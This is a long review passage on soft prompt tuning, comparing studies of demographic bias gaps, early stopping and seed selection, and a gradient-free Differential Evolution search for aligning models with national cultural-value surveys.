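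One method added a short reminder about bias to the prompt. With it, Mistral's correct answers to the unclear questions rose from 36% to 90%. On the clear questions, its bias score improved from 4.7% to 3.1%, but correct answers fell from 77% to 17% because the model answered "unknown" 77% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a milder version of the same effect when prompted to reason step by step about bias. Its correct answers rose from 79% to 98% on the unclear questions and fell from 89% to 71% on the clear ones.

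When the researchers removed "unknown" from the options, the added phrase still lowered Mistral's correct answers on the clear questions from 88% to 66%. The instruction had therefore made the model worse at using evidence in the text, not just more cautious.

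## Soft prompts trained only for a task: bias gaps, seeds and early stopping

A soft prompt trained only to perform a task can still treat groups of people differently, because its training objective does not refer to groups. In *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias*, Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023) trained soft prompts to classify the sentiment of short texts, then compared the errors for different groups. They wanted to measure bias, whereas the researchers in the previous section wanted to reduce it. They argued that a written prompt can introduce its author's bias, and they expected full fine-tuning to give a less accurate picture of the bias already in a model. They hoped to avoid both problems by using soft prompts, which need no human wording and have very few trained parameters.

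### Measuring the gaps

Tian and colleagues used seven frozen models. Five were general language models from the OPT family, with between 350 million and 13 billion weights, and two were versions of Galactica, a model for scientific text, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. Each soft prompt had eight virtual tokens, or between 8,192 and 40,960 trained numbers depending on the width of the model. Training raised the probability that the model would answer a text with the right word out of "positive", "negative" and "neutral".

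The training texts came from one of two datasets. SemEval contains English tweets rated for sentiment from −3 to 3, and the researchers counted −1, 0 and 1 as neutral. SST-5 contains sentences from film reviews with five sentiment labels, and the researchers counted only the middle label as neutral. A mildly positive text is therefore neutral in SemEval but positive in SST-5.

To test for bias, the researchers used template sentences with a blank for a word that describes a group. "Being ___ feels like a trap" is negative whichever word fills the blank, and "I identify as ___" is always neutral. If the error rate changes with the word, the model is treating the groups differently.

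They measured this with the false positive rate (FPR). For the label "positive", it is the share of negative and neutral sentences about a group that the model wrongly calls positive. The gap for a group g is

gap(g) = FPR(g) − median FPR of all groups

Suppose the model wrongly labels as positive 12% of the sentences about adults, 10% of those about young people and 7% of those about old people. The median is 10%, so the gaps are +2, 0 and −3 percentage points. Old people benefit least from these mistakes. Young people have a gap of zero because their rate is the median, even though the model still mislabels 10% of the sentences about them.

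The gap for the label "negative" works the same way but has the opposite meaning. A gap above zero means the model calls that group's positive and neutral sentences negative unusually often.

### Which groups the errors favoured

For each model, Tian and colleagues averaged the gap over five soft prompts and calculated a 95% confidence interval. They then counted the models whose whole interval lay above zero and subtracted the number whose whole interval lay below it. In the table, −7 means that all seven models had intervals entirely below zero.

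| Group | SemEval, wrongly positive | SemEval, wrongly negative | SST-5, wrongly positive | SST-5, wrongly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asexual | −5 | 5 | −7 | 3 |
| Homosexual | 1 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| Heterosexual | −2 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Adult | 2 | −6 | 5 | −1 |
| Old | −1 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Young | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The results are clearest for sentences about asexual people, which had fewer favourable errors and more unfavourable ones with both datasets. Sentences about homosexual people were also more likely to be wrongly classified as negative with both. Sentences about heterosexual people had fewer errors of both kinds, which could simply mean that the models classified them more accurately.

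The table contains 168 intervals, so about eight would exclude zero by chance even if there were no gaps. Values of 1 or 2 are therefore weak evidence of a gap. A value of 5 or more is much harder to explain by chance, although the seven models aren't fully independent tests, because they come from only two families and classified the same sentences.

Larger models also had gaps. With SST-5, the gap for asexual people was below zero at every size from 350 million to 13 billion weights. But the counts record only the direction of a gap, so they can't show whether gaps grow or shrink as models get larger. In *Efficient Evaluation of Bias in Large Language Models Through Prompt Tuning*, a workshop version of the study, Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023) tested OPT and LLaMA models and again reported disparities across age and sexuality.

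The training data affected how the age bias appeared. With SST-5, adults received more favourable errors and old people fewer. With SemEval, the main difference was that adults received fewer unfavourable errors. The frozen models and test sentences were the same, so the soft prompts must have caused the difference, possibly because the boundary between neutral and positive differs between the two datasets. The measured gap therefore depends on the soft prompt as well as the frozen model, which weakens the case for soft prompts as a neutral way of measuring a model's own bias.

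The wording of the templates also matters. One reads "It made me feel ___, which I liked", and people seldom write that they liked feeling old. Some of the gap for old people may therefore come from ordinary associations of the word "old" rather than prejudice.

### Whether the bias comes from the frozen model

The bias gaps were measured on each model with its soft prompt. Without the same measurement on the frozen model alone, they don't show whether training caused the bias or only revealed it.

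In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied how closely a model's biases with a prompt follow its biases without one. They tested four models of 7 to 70 billion weights, using text prompts rather than soft prompts. Each test sentence mentions two people by occupation, and the model has to choose which one a pronoun in the sentence refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They obtained the model's choices first by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations, and then by asking a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples.

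The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. If a model associated an occupation with men before prompting, it almost always did so afterwards. On multiple-choice questions about other kinds of bias, the lowest correlation in any model was 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. If soft prompts behave similarly, the age gaps that Tian and colleagues found should follow the frozen models more closely than the sexuality gaps do.

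Prompting can change the amount of bias even when the correlation is high. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, a simple multiple-choice prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the correlation was 0.94. The ranking of occupations stayed much the same, but the differences became smaller.

Some prompts did change the pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues added false generalisations that reverse common stereotypes, such as the claim that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation became negative in three of the models (−0.62 in Llama 3 8B, for example) but remained at 0.87 in Falcon 40B. A virtual token can take the value of any word's embedding, so a soft prompt could in principle reproduce the effect of any text prompt of the same length. However, training on sentiment labels does not specifically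 optimise it to do so.

Sivakumar and colleagues report a correlation and do not claim that it is causal. Their results make it plausible that much of the bias in a task-trained soft prompt comes from the frozen model, but training can also add problems.

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) measured this by testing four chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights before and after training them on ordinary conversations. They trained the models using prompt tuning, its variant P-Tuning, LoRA and IA³, which trains vectors that scale the model's internal activations. The test was a short version of BBQ, the bias test from the end of the previous section. Prompt tuning and P-Tuning lowered accuracy on both the clear and the unclear questions, while IA³ caused no significant deterioration.

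This is an adverse shift, since training unrelated to bias made the models worse at a bias test. But the shift was mainly a loss of accuracy, and the methods differed less in how strongly the wrong answers followed stereotypes. The researchers suggest that prompt-based methods may bypass a model's safeguards because they alter its input directly. Untrained soft prompts would be a useful control here too, since they might also lower accuracy.

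### Fifteen seeds, five results

Because prompt tuning is unstable, Tian and colleagues trained 15 soft prompts with different seeds for each model and dataset. They calculated the average gaps and confidence intervals from only the five with the highest accuracy on held-out texts. The intervals therefore show how much the gaps varied among the most accurate third of the soft prompts, but the variation across all 15 would matter more to someone who trains one soft prompt and uses it.

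The other ten may have had larger gaps, because error rates can differ more between groups when a soft prompt is less accurate. Suppose one soft prompt produces errors on 20% of the sentences about one group and 10% about another, while a better one produces errors on 4% and 2%. The first group has twice the error rate in both cases, but the difference falls from 10 points to 2. Keeping the most accurate soft prompts may therefore have made the models look fairer than a typical run would. Plotting the gap against accuracy for all 15 would show whether it did.

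Such a plot could also help a user choose between soft prompts with nearly the same accuracy, by showing which has the smallest gap. The user would then have to measure that gap again on new sentences, because picking the smallest of several gaps favours prompts that did well by chance.

### The stopping rule

Each of the 15 runs lasted at least 2,500 steps. After that, training stopped as soon as a new held-out loss reading was higher than all of the previous five.

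Suppose the last five readings are 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50. The next two readings have different consequences:

| New reading | Previous five readings | Highest of the five | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.515 | 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.52 | Training continues |
| 0.53 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.515 | 0.515 | Training stops |

The 0.515 reading is worse than the four before it but still below 0.52. The next reading, 0.53, is higher than all the readings it is compared with, which no longer include 0.52.

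The rule allows small fluctuations. A stricter rule that stopped whenever the loss rose above its lowest value so far would have ended this run at the fourth reading, when the loss went from 0.49 to 0.51. Training continues only while each new reading is no higher than the highest of the previous five, so that maximum can't increase and the loss can't keep rising indefinitely. The loss can stay level for thousands of steps, though, while the virtual tokens keep changing.

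After training stops, the user still has to choose which version of the soft prompt to keep. In the example, the last version has a loss of 0.53, the highest of the seven readings. If the program saved a copy at every reading, the user could go back to the third, which had the lowest loss, 0.49. Another copy may have the highest held-out accuracy, because accuracy depends only on whether the right label is the most probable, while the loss also depends on how probable it is. Tian and colleagues explain how they chose five runs out of 15, but not which copy they kept from each run.

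### What the rule selects for

This kind of early stopping protects against overfitting to the task. Tian and colleagues also used held-out accuracy to choose the learning rate, the number of virtual tokens and the five best seeds. Every choice therefore favoured good sentiment classification, regardless of the group gaps.

The soft prompt that performs best on the task can be less fair than one that performs worse. For example, two soft prompts might be tested on equal numbers of sentences about adults and old people. With the first, the model misclassifies 5% of the sentences in each group. With the second, it misclassifies 1% of those about adults and 7% of those about old people. The second has a lower overall error rate (4%, compared with 5%), so a user who selects by accuracy will choose it despite the gap of 6 percentage points between the groups.

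Another weakness of held-out loss is that it is measured on ordinary tweets or film reviews. Many of these presumably don't mention anyone's age or sexuality, so an error that affects only sentences about old people would hardly change the average. Early stopping may still reduce gaps indirectly by preventing errors in general. But selecting for a small gap requires measuring it at each saved copy, using held-out sentences that mention the groups.

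### Studies that vary the stopping point

No study appears to have varied only when soft prompt training stops and measured the effect on gaps between groups. The robot-control experiment described earlier compared 750 training steps with 2,000, but it measured success at kitchen tasks. Three other studies provide indirect evidence.

Taraghi and colleagues compared one pass through the training data with five and found no consistent effect on fairness or safety. This result combines prompt tuning with the three other methods, so it could hide an effect on soft prompts. The comparison also used a learning rate of 0.00002, one-fiftieth of the rate that Tian and colleagues chose for most of their models, so the virtual tokens may have changed little even after five passes. In a separate comparison, the lower of two learning rates tended to harm fairness less, which suggests that fairness may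 depend more on how much the trained values change than on how long training lasts.

There is stronger evidence that task performance and fairness can have different best stopping points, but it comes from pre-training, the initial training of all of a model's weights. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) took copies of Pythia-6.9b, a research model with 6.9 billion weights, saved during training and tested them on questions about the gender of people in various occupations. Their measure compares the model's probabilities with the correct answer, separately for men and women. Stopping at about 80,000 steps reduced the gap between men and women from 0.73 to 0.05, and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a general test of word prediction, by only 1.7%.

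Someone who chose the copy with the better LAMBADA score would therefore have kept the much more biased one. However, the result comes from a single training run, and the researchers found the best stopping point using the same questions they used to measure the improvement. They also warn that stopping there could make other kinds of bias worse.

Cherepanova and colleagues came closest to choosing a soft prompt's stopping point by fairness. They trained soft prompts with a fairness penalty in the loss for 20 passes through the data and compared the versions after each pass. They discarded a version if another was better on accuracy or fairness and no worse on the other. From the rest, they reported the most accurate version with a parity ratio of at least 0.9. To calculate this ratio, they took the rates at which men and women receive a positive prediction and divided the lower by the higher,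 so 1 means equal rates.

When Mistral 7B predicted people's incomes from the Adult dataset, the parity ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. When it predicted who had public health coverage, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.92 and accuracy fell from 67% to 56%. The researchers calculated parity on the test data when choosing between versions, so the reported ratios may be too favourable. The figures also combine the effects of choosing a version and of the fairness penalty. Separating them would require training a soft prompt on the task loss alone, saving it at regular intervals and comparing the version with the lowest loss to the one with the smallest gap.

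## Cultural values: a search without gradients, and what tuning its settings gained

All the soft prompts described so far were trained by gradient descent, which needs a loss that changes smoothly with the virtual tokens. Some descriptions of behaviour don't provide one, such as the scores that social scientists often calculate from survey answers to describe a country's values. A small change to a soft prompt usually leaves a model's survey answers, and so its scores, unchanged. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts on such scores with a search method that needs no gradients. They wanted models to answer a values survey as people in Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India do.

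They also tested the finished soft prompts on other measures of culture and tried 15 combinations of settings for the search. The combination that matched the survey best produced by far the worst written answers.

### From 24 answers to six scores

The survey is the Values Survey Module (VSM13), based on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions about values and six about the respondent, with answers from 1 to 5. The answers about values give six indices, each scored from roughly 0 to 100: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

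Each index depends on four questions. The formula for power distance is

PDI = 35(Q7 − Q2) + 25(Q20 − Q23) + C

where Q7 is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that shifts the scale. If C is 30 and a model answers these four questions with 3, 2, 3 and 4, its power distance is 35 − 25 + 30 = 40.

The survey error compares the model's six indices, d₁ to d₆, with the published indices of the target country, t₁ to t₆:

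E = (|d₁ − t₁| + … + |d₆ − t₆|) / 6

An error of 10 means that the model's indices differ from the country's by 10 points on average. Masoud and colleagues chose Hofstede's framework because it is widely accepted, though they acknowledge that critics fault it for broad generalisations about countries.

### Why the survey error gives no gradient

The formulas are simple, but the step before them makes gradient-based tuning difficult because it turns the model's probabilities into a single digit. Suppose a model gives the answers 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, and always answers with the most probable digit. A small change to the soft prompt might shift the first two probabilities to 0.46 and 0.44. The answer is still 3, so the survey error stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero and can't be used to decide which way to move the virtual tokens.

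When answer 4 overtakes answer 3, the error jumps. Changing one answer by one point moves an index by 25, 35 or 40 points, depending on the question, and can change the average error by up to 6.7. Between these jumps, the error stays constant over wide ranges.

There are also no correct answers to train on, because the published scores give a country's indices rather than the digit a model should choose for each question. Many different sets of answers produce the same index. The usual loss cannot be used because it raises the probability of a known answer.

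Masoud and colleagues call the objective "inherently non-differentiable", but a smooth version seems possible. It would replace the chosen digit with the expected answer, which is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the expected answer rises from 3.62 to 3.64 after the change, so gradient descent could be used. The survey's formulas already use averages over many people, and an expected answer is the closest equivalent for a single model. The study's main comparison doesn't include a soft prompt trained this way, so it can't show whether searching without gradients worked better than using them.

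### Differential Evolution

Differential Evolution is a search method that needs only a score for each candidate. Here, each candidate is a complete soft prompt, and its score is the model's survey error with that prompt attached.

The search starts with a population of several candidate soft prompts. The program attaches each one to the frozen model, asks all 24 questions and calculates the survey error. It then goes through the candidates one at a time, using three operations to try to replace each with a better one.

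The first is mutation, which combines several candidates into a new one:

v = x + β(x_best − x + b − c)

Here x is the candidate that the program may replace, x_best is the one with the lowest error so far, and b and c are two others picked at random. The mutation rate β sets the size of the step. The formula moves x towards the best candidate and adds the difference between b and c, which varies the direction.

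The same calculation applies to every number in the soft prompt. Suppose that one number is 0.010 in x, 0.020 in the best candidate, 0.012 in b and 0.006 in c. With a mutation rate of 0.9, the new value is

0.010 + 0.9(0.020 − 0.010) + 0.9(0.012 − 0.006) = 0.0244

The move towards the best candidate adds 0.009 and the random difference adds 0.0054. The result lies beyond the best candidate's value, so mutation can reach values that no candidate had before. The program moves any value outside fixed bounds back to the nearest bound.

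Recombination then mixes the mutant with the old candidate. For each number, the program takes the mutant's value with a probability equal to the recombination rate and otherwise keeps the old one. At a rate of 0.9, the number in the example becomes 0.0244 nine times out of ten and stays at 0.010 otherwise. At least one number always comes from the mutant, so the trial candidate is never a copy of x.

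The last operation is selection. The program runs the model on all 24 questions again with the trial candidate attached. If the survey error is lower than it was with x, the trial replaces x. Otherwise, x stays. Once every candidate has been compared with its trial, the generation ends and the next begins.

Selection ensures that the lowest error in the population never rises, but it also discards a trial that scores the same as the old candidate. On a staircase, this happens whenever the trial leads to the same 24 answers, so candidates on a flat step can't drift gradually towards its edge and have to cross it in a single jump.

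### Seven candidates and a rule for stopping

Masoud and colleagues used soft prompts of 10 virtual tokens, or 40,960 numbers for a model of width 4,096. Their search used a population of seven candidates, with mutation and recombination rates of 0.9. They used one seed throughout.

The search ran for at most 50 generations, so it tried no more than 357 soft prompts, including the seven it started with. Each prompt needed 24 short answers, for a total of at most about 8,600. The search has no backward pass, so it needs less memory than ordinary soft prompt tuning.

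The search could also end early if it converged. Programs for Differential Evolution usually test this by checking whether all candidates have nearly the same score, and the tolerance here was one billionth. As the seven candidates become more alike, the differences in the mutation formula shrink, and so do the steps, which would reach zero if all the candidates were identical.

Convergence shows that the search can no longer improve its result, but that result may still be poor. Because the error changes in steps, seven quite different soft prompts could have exactly the same score, and a test based only on scores would then end the search too soon. Unlike early stopping on held-out loss, the rule uses no other data, so it can't detect when a soft prompt is getting better at the survey and worse at everything else.

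### Why the starting words matter

Each candidate started from the embedding of a word or phrase. For a population of seven, the words were "answer", "China", "culture", "individualistic", "values", "solution" and "collectivistic". The paper lists the words by population size, not by country, and every list includes "China".

Seven candidates are very few for a space of some 40,000 dimensions. Mutation only adds and subtracts existing candidates, so with mutation alone the search could never leave the space spanned by the seven starting points, which has at most six dimensions. Recombination widens the search by deciding separately for each number whether to use the mutant's value. But at a rate of 0.9, the trial takes about nine tenths of its numbers from the mutant and stays close to it. If all seven candidates shared the same value for one number, that number could never change.

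The starting words should therefore strongly influence where the search can go. Gradient descent is less restricted because the gradient can point in any direction, including one that no starting word suggests. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Testing it would require repeating the search with unrelated words, and with the same words under several seeds.

The main results also can't show how much the evolution contributed, because they compare the finished soft prompt with text prompts but not with the best of the seven starting candidates. Some of the improvement may come from trying seven words and keeping the best one.

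### Success on the survey itself

Masoud and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Mistral 7B and a DeepSeek model (1.5 billion). They compared the trained soft prompt with a text prompt that tells the model to answer as a citizen of the country. The table shows the survey error with the text prompt first, then with the soft prompt.

| Country | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek 1.5B |
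|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 26.33 → 13.91 | 37.13 → 7.74 | 16.83 → 8.93 | 18.07 → 10.18 |
| United States | 21.94 → 2.86 | 22.98 → 12.77 | 17.99 → 9.06 | 20.07 → 15.73 |
| China | 28.32 → 15.34 | 27.90 → 13.55 | 26.24 → 12.61 | 27.07 → 14.13 |
| India | 28.32 → 15.34 | 25.33 → 11.00 | 11.55 → 15.72 | 11.55 → 8.00 |

The error fell in 15 of the 16 cases, often by half. The best result was for the United States on Llama 3.1 8B, where the model's indices were within three points of the published ones on average.

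The figures for India on Llama 3.1 8B are probably a mistake, because they are identical to those for China. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that the error for India fell from 17.03 to 9.69, and its figures for the other three countries match the table. So the error for India probably did fall, but from a different starting point than the table shows.

The exception was India on Mistral 7B, where the survey error rose from 11.55 to 15.72. Overfitting can't explain the increase, because the search was minimising this same error. Selection always keeps the lowest error found, so no soft prompt the search tried can have scored below 15.72. All seven starting words must therefore have given a higher error than the text prompt alone, and the search never brought it back down to that level. Comparing the final soft prompt with no soft prompt would have been enough to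 reject it.

Some of the starting errors are suspiciously identical. For China, Mistral has an error of 26.24 with the text prompt, and three of the four models have exactly the same error when the text prompt also includes written examples. Similar matches occur for the other countries. One possible explanation is that each of these models answered every question with the same digit. All the differences in the formulas would then be zero and each index would equal its constant C, so every such model would have the same error whichever digit it chose.

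If so, some of the large improvements started from a model that wasn't really answering the survey. India's low starting error on Mistral might then only mean that India's scores happen to be close to those constants.

Even the clear improvements are in the training objective, because the table reports error on the same 24 questions the search used to choose soft prompts. Holding out individual questions would be difficult, because each index needs all four of its questions. But the indices share no questions, so one could train on four indices and test on the other two. Without such a test, we need other measures to tell whether the models became more like people in the target countries.

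### A second survey and a knowledge test

The search did not use the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. Masoud and colleagues measured each model's error on this survey with the text prompt, with the text prompt plus examples, and with the soft prompt. For the examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences about the country's culture. Those for India described the central role of family and community in decisions and the respect for traditions and religious practices. The table gives the errors in that order, and lower is better.

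| Country | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 5.16 / 5.12 / 6.28 | 7.52 / 3.90 / 6.01 | 9.71 / 5.08 / 5.11 | 7.30 / 5.40 / 6.43 |
| United States | 4.68 / 4.13 / 3.74 | 4.01 / 3.43 / 3.83 | 4.93 / 3.28 / 2.59 | 9.89 / 6.04 / 2.44 |
| China | 6.31 / 3.96 / 6.15 | 6.25 / 4.63 / 6.23 | 9.82 / 3.31 / 2.98 | 8.37 / 8.86 / 6.19 |
| India | 5.87 / 5.94 / 7.13 | 5.72 / 4.00 / 6.46 | 9.71 / 5.75 / 3.08 | 8.26 / 8.81 / 5.73 |

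The soft prompt had a lower error than the plain text prompt in 13 of 16 cases, so some of the change carried over to a survey the prompt wasn't trained on. Two written sentences did better than the soft prompt in seven of the eight cases for the Llama models, but in only two of the eight for Mistral and DeepSeek. With a Llama model, writing the two sentences would usually have been easier and more effective. One practical advantage of the soft prompt is that its ten virtual tokens take up less of the input than written examples.

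In four cases, the error fell on one survey and rose on the other. With the Saudi soft prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, the error on Hofstede's survey fell by almost half, while the error on the World Values Survey rose from 5.16 to 6.28. The reverse happened with the Indian soft prompt on Mistral, which had failed on its training objective but reduced the World Values Survey error from 9.71 to 3.08.

For the second survey, the paper also reports Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. With the soft prompt, tau rose on three models and stayed at 0.5 on Llama 3.2 3B. Each model's values are the same for all four countries, so there are four results, not 16.

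Masoud and colleagues used a benchmark called CulturalBench to test factual knowledge about cultures, which is different from sharing their values. Compared with the plain text prompt, the soft prompt raised accuracy in seven cases, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in two. DeepSeek improved for all four countries, for example from 18% to 47% on questions about China. The three larger models mostly got worse or stayed the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy for China fell from 62.7% to 49.2%.

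The test is small. The percentages for China are consistent with a set of 59 questions, so this fall would be a difference of eight answers. But accuracy for China fell on all three of the larger models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The soft prompt for China may therefore have made these models worse at recalling information about the country.

### What the judge models preferred

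Choosing a digit from 1 to 5 is unlike most uses of a chatbot, so Masoud and colleagues also tested longer answers. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, compared an answer from the base model with one from the model with the soft prompt, in random order. Each chose the more culturally appropriate answer or a tie, and the majority decided. The judges' instructions mention suitable values, but also natural, coherent writing and avoiding stereotypes.

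The soft prompt won more comparisons than the base model in 13 of 16 cases. But these judgements don't correspond to the survey errors, as a few cases show. The last column gives the share of comparisons won by the soft prompt, then the share won by the base model.

| Model and country | Survey error | World Values Survey error | CulturalBench | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, United States | 21.94 → 2.86 | 4.68 → 3.74 | 90% → 90% | 67% / 20% |
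| Llama 3.2 3B, United States | 22.98 → 12.77 | 4.01 → 3.83 | 85% → 75% | 40% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B, India | 11.55 → 15.72 | 9.71 → 3.08 | 63% → 61% | 77% / 20% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, China | 27.07 → 14.13 | 8.37 → 6.19 | 18% → 47% | 30% / 50% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, India | 11.55 → 8.00 | 8.26 → 5.73 | 25% → 48% | 27% / 37% |

The judges gave their highest share of wins to the soft prompt for India on Mistral, even though it was the only soft prompt that raised the survey error. On DeepSeek, the soft prompts for China and India improved the other three measures, but the judges preferred the base model's answers.

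All three judges come from one company and may share biases about other cultures, and no panel of people from the four countries checked their verdicts. The percentages are consistent with 30 comparisons per case, which would make the result for India on DeepSeek a difference of only three wins.

Sample answers in the paper show problems that the survey error doesn't measure. With the Saudi soft prompt, the model describes itself as a devout Muslim from Mecca and a descendant of the Prophet Muhammad, which is a caricature of a Saudi citizen even if its survey answers are close to the national average. With the Chinese soft prompt, the model starts answering a question about its character but ends up repeating its instructions.

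When the order of the options changes, the sample answers stay consistent for three of the countries. With the Indian soft prompt, the model chose the first option whether it was "individualistic" or "collectivistic", so its answer reflected the option's position and not a value. Masoud and colleagues nevertheless present the samples as evidence of robustness to option order.

### The search over 15 settings

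Masoud and colleagues used a random search to see whether Differential Evolution had better hyperparameters. They tried 15 combinations, picked at random from 384 possible ones, all with China as the target. The options were six soft prompt lengths from 10 to 100 virtual tokens, four mutation rates and four recombination rates, from 0.2 to 0.9, and population sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 30.

For each combination, they recorded the survey error and a score from the judge models. The soft prompt with the lowest survey error, 12.49, had a judge score of only 10.0, while the other 14 scored between 61.7 and 80.0.

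Selecting settings by survey error, the training objective, would have picked the only one of the 15 combinations whose written answers the judges rejected almost every time. Its survey error was 2.85 points lower than the 15.34 from the settings in the main experiments, but its judge score was more than 50 points below that of any other combination.

A likely reason is that the survey requires a single digit. A soft prompt can lead the model to choose suitable digits and still ruin its ability to write a coherent paragraph, because the survey error is calculated only from the digits. DPCE, the debiasing method that achieved a nearly perfect stereotype score while destroying BERT's language ability, failed in a similar way. However, the other 14 combinations all had acceptable judge scores, and one extreme case doesn't prove that lowering the survey error generally makes the writing worse.

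A better rule would exclude candidates with low judge scores before comparing survey errors. Any minimum score between 10 and 61.7 would have excluded only the combination with the error of 12.49. The chosen soft prompt would then need a final test on new questions.

Even judged by survey error alone, the search gained little. The settings in the main experiments did better than 13 of the 15 combinations, and one of the other two was the one with the ruined answers. These settings had probably benefited from earlier tuning. In the March 2025 version, Masoud and colleagues say they set both rates to 0.9 because this gave the best outcomes, but none of the 15 combinations listed there has both rates at 0.9, so the tests that led to this choice must have taken place outside the reported search.

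### How far the search can be trusted

The March 2025 version reported different results for its own search of 15 combinations. The lowest error was 13.74, with 10 virtual tokens, a mutation rate of 0.9, a recombination rate of 0.5 and 20 candidates. Four combinations did better than the main settings, compared with two in the revised paper. The March version included no judge scores, so readers could not tell whether the soft prompt with the lowest error could still produce sensible text.

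The 15 combinations in the earlier version produced only nine different error values. Four of them ended at 19.99, although they differed in the number of virtual tokens, both rates and the population size. This is consistent with an error that changes in steps, because different soft prompts can lead to the same answers. It also suggests that many searches got stuck on the same flat steps.

Masoud and colleagues found no consistent relationship between any one setting and the error. With 15 combinations and four settings changing at once, only a very strong effect would have been visible. Each population size also came with its own list of starting words. A population of five used only single words such as "China" and "values", while one of 30 also included "Group harmony" and "Obedience is a Core Value". If the larger population had done better, the cause could have been either the additional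 candidates or their starting phrases.

Each combination appears to have been run only once, so the variation between seeds is unknown, and a difference like the 1.6 points between 13.74 and 15.34 could be luck. A one-point change in a single survey answer can move the error by more than that. Repeating the best few combinations with several seeds would have been more informative than trying more combinations once each.

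The search also covered only China. Masoud and colleagues did not rerun their main experiments with a better setting, so their results for the other countries and models all come from the original settings. It is unclear whether a combination that suits China would also suit Saudi Arabia or a smaller model.

### Longer soft prompts did not help

In a separate test, again for China, the researchers changed only the number of virtual tokens. The survey error was almost the same with 10 virtual tokens (15.34) as with 20 (15.35). It was higher with every longer soft prompt: 19.15 with 40 tokens, 17.90 with 60, 19.99 with 80 and 17.90 with 100.

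In the March 2025 version, the researchers suggest that the extra tokens may have caused overfitting. That explanation is wrong, because the error was measured on the training questions, where overfitting would lower it.

More likely, the search was too small for the longer soft prompts. With 100 virtual tokens, it had to cover 409,600 dimensions instead of 40,960, using the same seven candidates and the same number of generations. The test is therefore weak evidence of how long a soft prompt should be when it is trained by gradient descent.

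The effect of length also depended on the other settings. In the earlier random search, two combinations with 100 virtual tokens reached errors of 14.99 and 15.25, slightly better than the 15.34 with 10 virtual tokens. Neither combination used the population of seven from the main settings. All these results come from single runs, so they don't show that a longer soft prompt is worse. They do support starting with a short one, because it takes less compute.

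### The claim about overfitting

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues first presented the method in a 2024 workshop paper, *LLM Alignment Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, which described it as "mitigating overfitting". Another abstract of the paper, on the conference website, made the stronger claim that the method would give consistency with cultural dimensions "without the risk of overfitting". *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025), a later paper on cultural alignment, repeated the milder claim that the approach reduces overfitting because it trains only the soft prompt.

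The search adjusted 40,960 parameters to match six indices calculated from 24 answers. Although that is far fewer parameters than a whole model has, the search could easily fit the survey without changing anything else. Showing that the method reduces overfitting would require comparing it with full fine-tuning on the same target, but the main results in the 2025 paper compare it only with text prompts.

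The evidence suggests some overfitting. The survey error fell in almost every case, but the written examples often did better on the second survey, and knowledge of China declined in the three larger models. The combination with an error of 12.49 is the clearest example, because its close match to the survey did not extend to the model's written answers.

### Training on cultural knowledge instead

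The search has no gradient because it uses survey scores as its target. Le Bellier (2026), in *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues*, used a target that provides a gradient. She argues that values and social norms vary too much with region, age, gender and social position to be attributed to a whole country. Everyday knowledge, such as which side of the road people drive on, is more likely to be shared by everyone in a culture.

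Le Bellier therefore used multiple-choice questions from a dataset called BLEnD. One asks for a common snack for preschool children in Spain and offers candy, cilok, egg and fruit. The options come from different cultures, and the right answer is fruit. Because each question has a correct letter, the ordinary loss works and gradient descent can train the soft prompt. She trained a separate soft prompt for each culture from random starting values, using both prompt tuning and prefix tuning. Questions built from the same template never appeared in both the training and the test data, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering the wording.

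Le Bellier's preliminary experiments improved the models' cultural knowledge, but a model tuned on one culture also did better on the others. There is no obvious reason why a soft prompt trained on questions about Spain would contain facts about South Korea, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to handle this type of question, for example by always answering with a single letter.

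The same comparison would help interpret soft prompts trained on surveys. If the soft prompt for China also brought a model's answers closer to those of people in the United States, it would have made the model better at answering surveys in general. A large improvement for China alone would be much stronger evidence that the soft prompt had captured something specific to that country.

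## Language models that imitate human raters: the effect of initialisation

Companies that run chatbots often use a second language model, called a judge, to score the chatbot's replies, because having people read every conversation costs too much. A judge is useful only if it scores replies as people would. Janusko and colleagues trained soft prompts to bring judges' scores closer to those of a group of human annotators, and compared prompts initialised randomly with prompts initialised from words.

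The cultural search depended heavily on its seed words. Several studies between 2021 and 2026 tested whether the starting point matters less for gradient descent, with conflicting results.

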